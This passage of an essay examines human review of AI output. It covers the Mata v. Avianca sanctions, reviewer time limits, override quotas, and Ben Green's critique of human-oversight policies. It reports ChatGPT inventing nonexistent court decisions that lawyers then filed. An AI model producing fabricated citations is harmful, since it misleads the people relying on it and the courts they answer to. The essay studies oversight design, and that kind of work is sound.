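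### Lawyers who trusted the AI

Lawyers face the opposite pressure, because courts punish them for accepting what the AI wrote. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and received citations to court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

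The judge did not object to lawyers using AI for help, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The lawyers in this case had also made matters worse by continuing to defend the invented decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court could not find them.

The signature identified someone who had promised the court that the filing was sound and who could have checked it. It revealed very little about how the errors arose, because the colleague who signed had not used ChatGPT.

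A strict rule suits this kind of error because the check is quick. Looking up a citation in a legal database might take two minutes and would catch nearly every invented case. Even if only 1% of an AI's citations were invented, the check would be worth doing as long as a false citation wasted more than 200 minutes of somebody's time, and a ruined filing easily wastes more than that. The radiologist cannot look up whether a faint shadow is a bleed, so punishing her for a wrong override can mean punishing an honest judgment that turned out badly.

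Fear of a fine will not improve every kind of checking. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists and still miss that it doesn't support her argument, because she would have to read the case to find that out.

### What targets do to a reviewer

The person who signs a reply may have little say in how long she can spend checking it. Suppose a careful five-minute check catches 80% of errors and a one-minute read catches 30%, and a doctor has 60 AI-drafted replies to review, six of them wrong. If her hospital allows one hour, she can only read each draft quickly, and about four wrong replies go out. If it allows five hours, she can check each one carefully, and about one does. The hospital chose between those outcomes when it set the time allowed, but the doctor signs the replies in both cases.

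She could use the hour better by sending the paperwork drafts after a glance and giving more time to the medication drafts. A target for the whole hour allows this, but a strict time limit for each item would not, even if the average time per item were the same.

An employer that worries about rubber-stamping might instead require a minimum override rate, in the hope of persuading a regulator that its staff really make the decisions, or of keeping them alert. But finding real errors takes time. If 10% of drafts are wrong and a five-minute check catches 80% of those, a doctor finds one error in every 12.5 drafts on average, which takes her just over an hour. Rewriting a correct draft enough to count as an override might take her 30 seconds, so she could meet the requirement much faster without looking for errors.

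A doctor with a full inbox and an override quota to meet has a strong reason to reject a few harmless drafts. These token overrides raise the false override rate and make the records look better without changing the catch rate. Requiring a written reason for each override would slow token overrides down, but it would slow real ones too.

A maximum override rate causes the reverse problem. If managers question anyone who rejects more than 5% of suggestions and 10% are wrong, even a reviewer who spots every error has to let half of them through to avoid being questioned. Making overrides harder can act as an unofficial limit, for example by requiring three extra clicks and a note to a supervisor.

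The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is harder to game than either quota, provided the employer also counts the correct suggestions that reviewers reject.

### Does the reviewer protect people or the system?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them. They depended on people overseeing algorithms well, and Green concluded from the research that people generally can't.

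The rest of the argument builds on that finding. If reviewers can't reliably correct an algorithm, adding a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm easier to defend without making it safe. An agency can answer its critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When someone comes to harm, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the reviewer for not stepping in.

Some evidence suggests that blame moves in this direction. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or regulators. The researchers attributed this to the impression that the person operating the technology controls it.

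Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's first step is the most open to challenge, because how well people catch errors varies so much, as the two tests with dangerous commands showed. Some reviewers are clearly useful on some tasks when they have enough time. But an agency can't know whether its own reviewers are useful until it tests them, so this objection supports Green's demand for evidence.

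A reviewer can be useful without being better than the algorithm on average, because reviewers do more than catch errors. The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted someone to explain her score and correct what was wrong. Someone who has lost a loan, a job or a benefit needs a person who will listen to facts the system never had, can change the decision, and has to give reasons for refusing. A named reviewer also makes it harder for an organisation to claim that the computer decided and nobody is responsible.

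It also doesn't require her to approve every decision in advance. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 automated decisions, and 10 of them are wrong. Five of the 10 people affected complain, along with 20 people whose decisions were correct. A reviewer who handles the complaints reads 25 files instead of 1,000, and one in five of the decisions she reviews is wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall. She has a reason to read closely, and each file includes an argument about what the system missed.

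This doesn't help the other five people. They may not know that an AI was involved, or that anything went wrong. A patient who gets a reply wrongly saying that a blood test can wait has no decision to appeal, and she may discover the error too late to put it right. Appeals suit loans and benefits much better than urgent medical advice, where somebody has to catch the error before it reaches the patient.

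For that kind of work, a hospital could keep the named reviewer and still meet Green's demand. Before switching the system on, it would have to show that its doctors catch enough of the errors in the time it allows them. If it went ahead without that evidence, a patient harmed by a missed error would have a claim against the people who approved the system as well as the doctor who pressed send.
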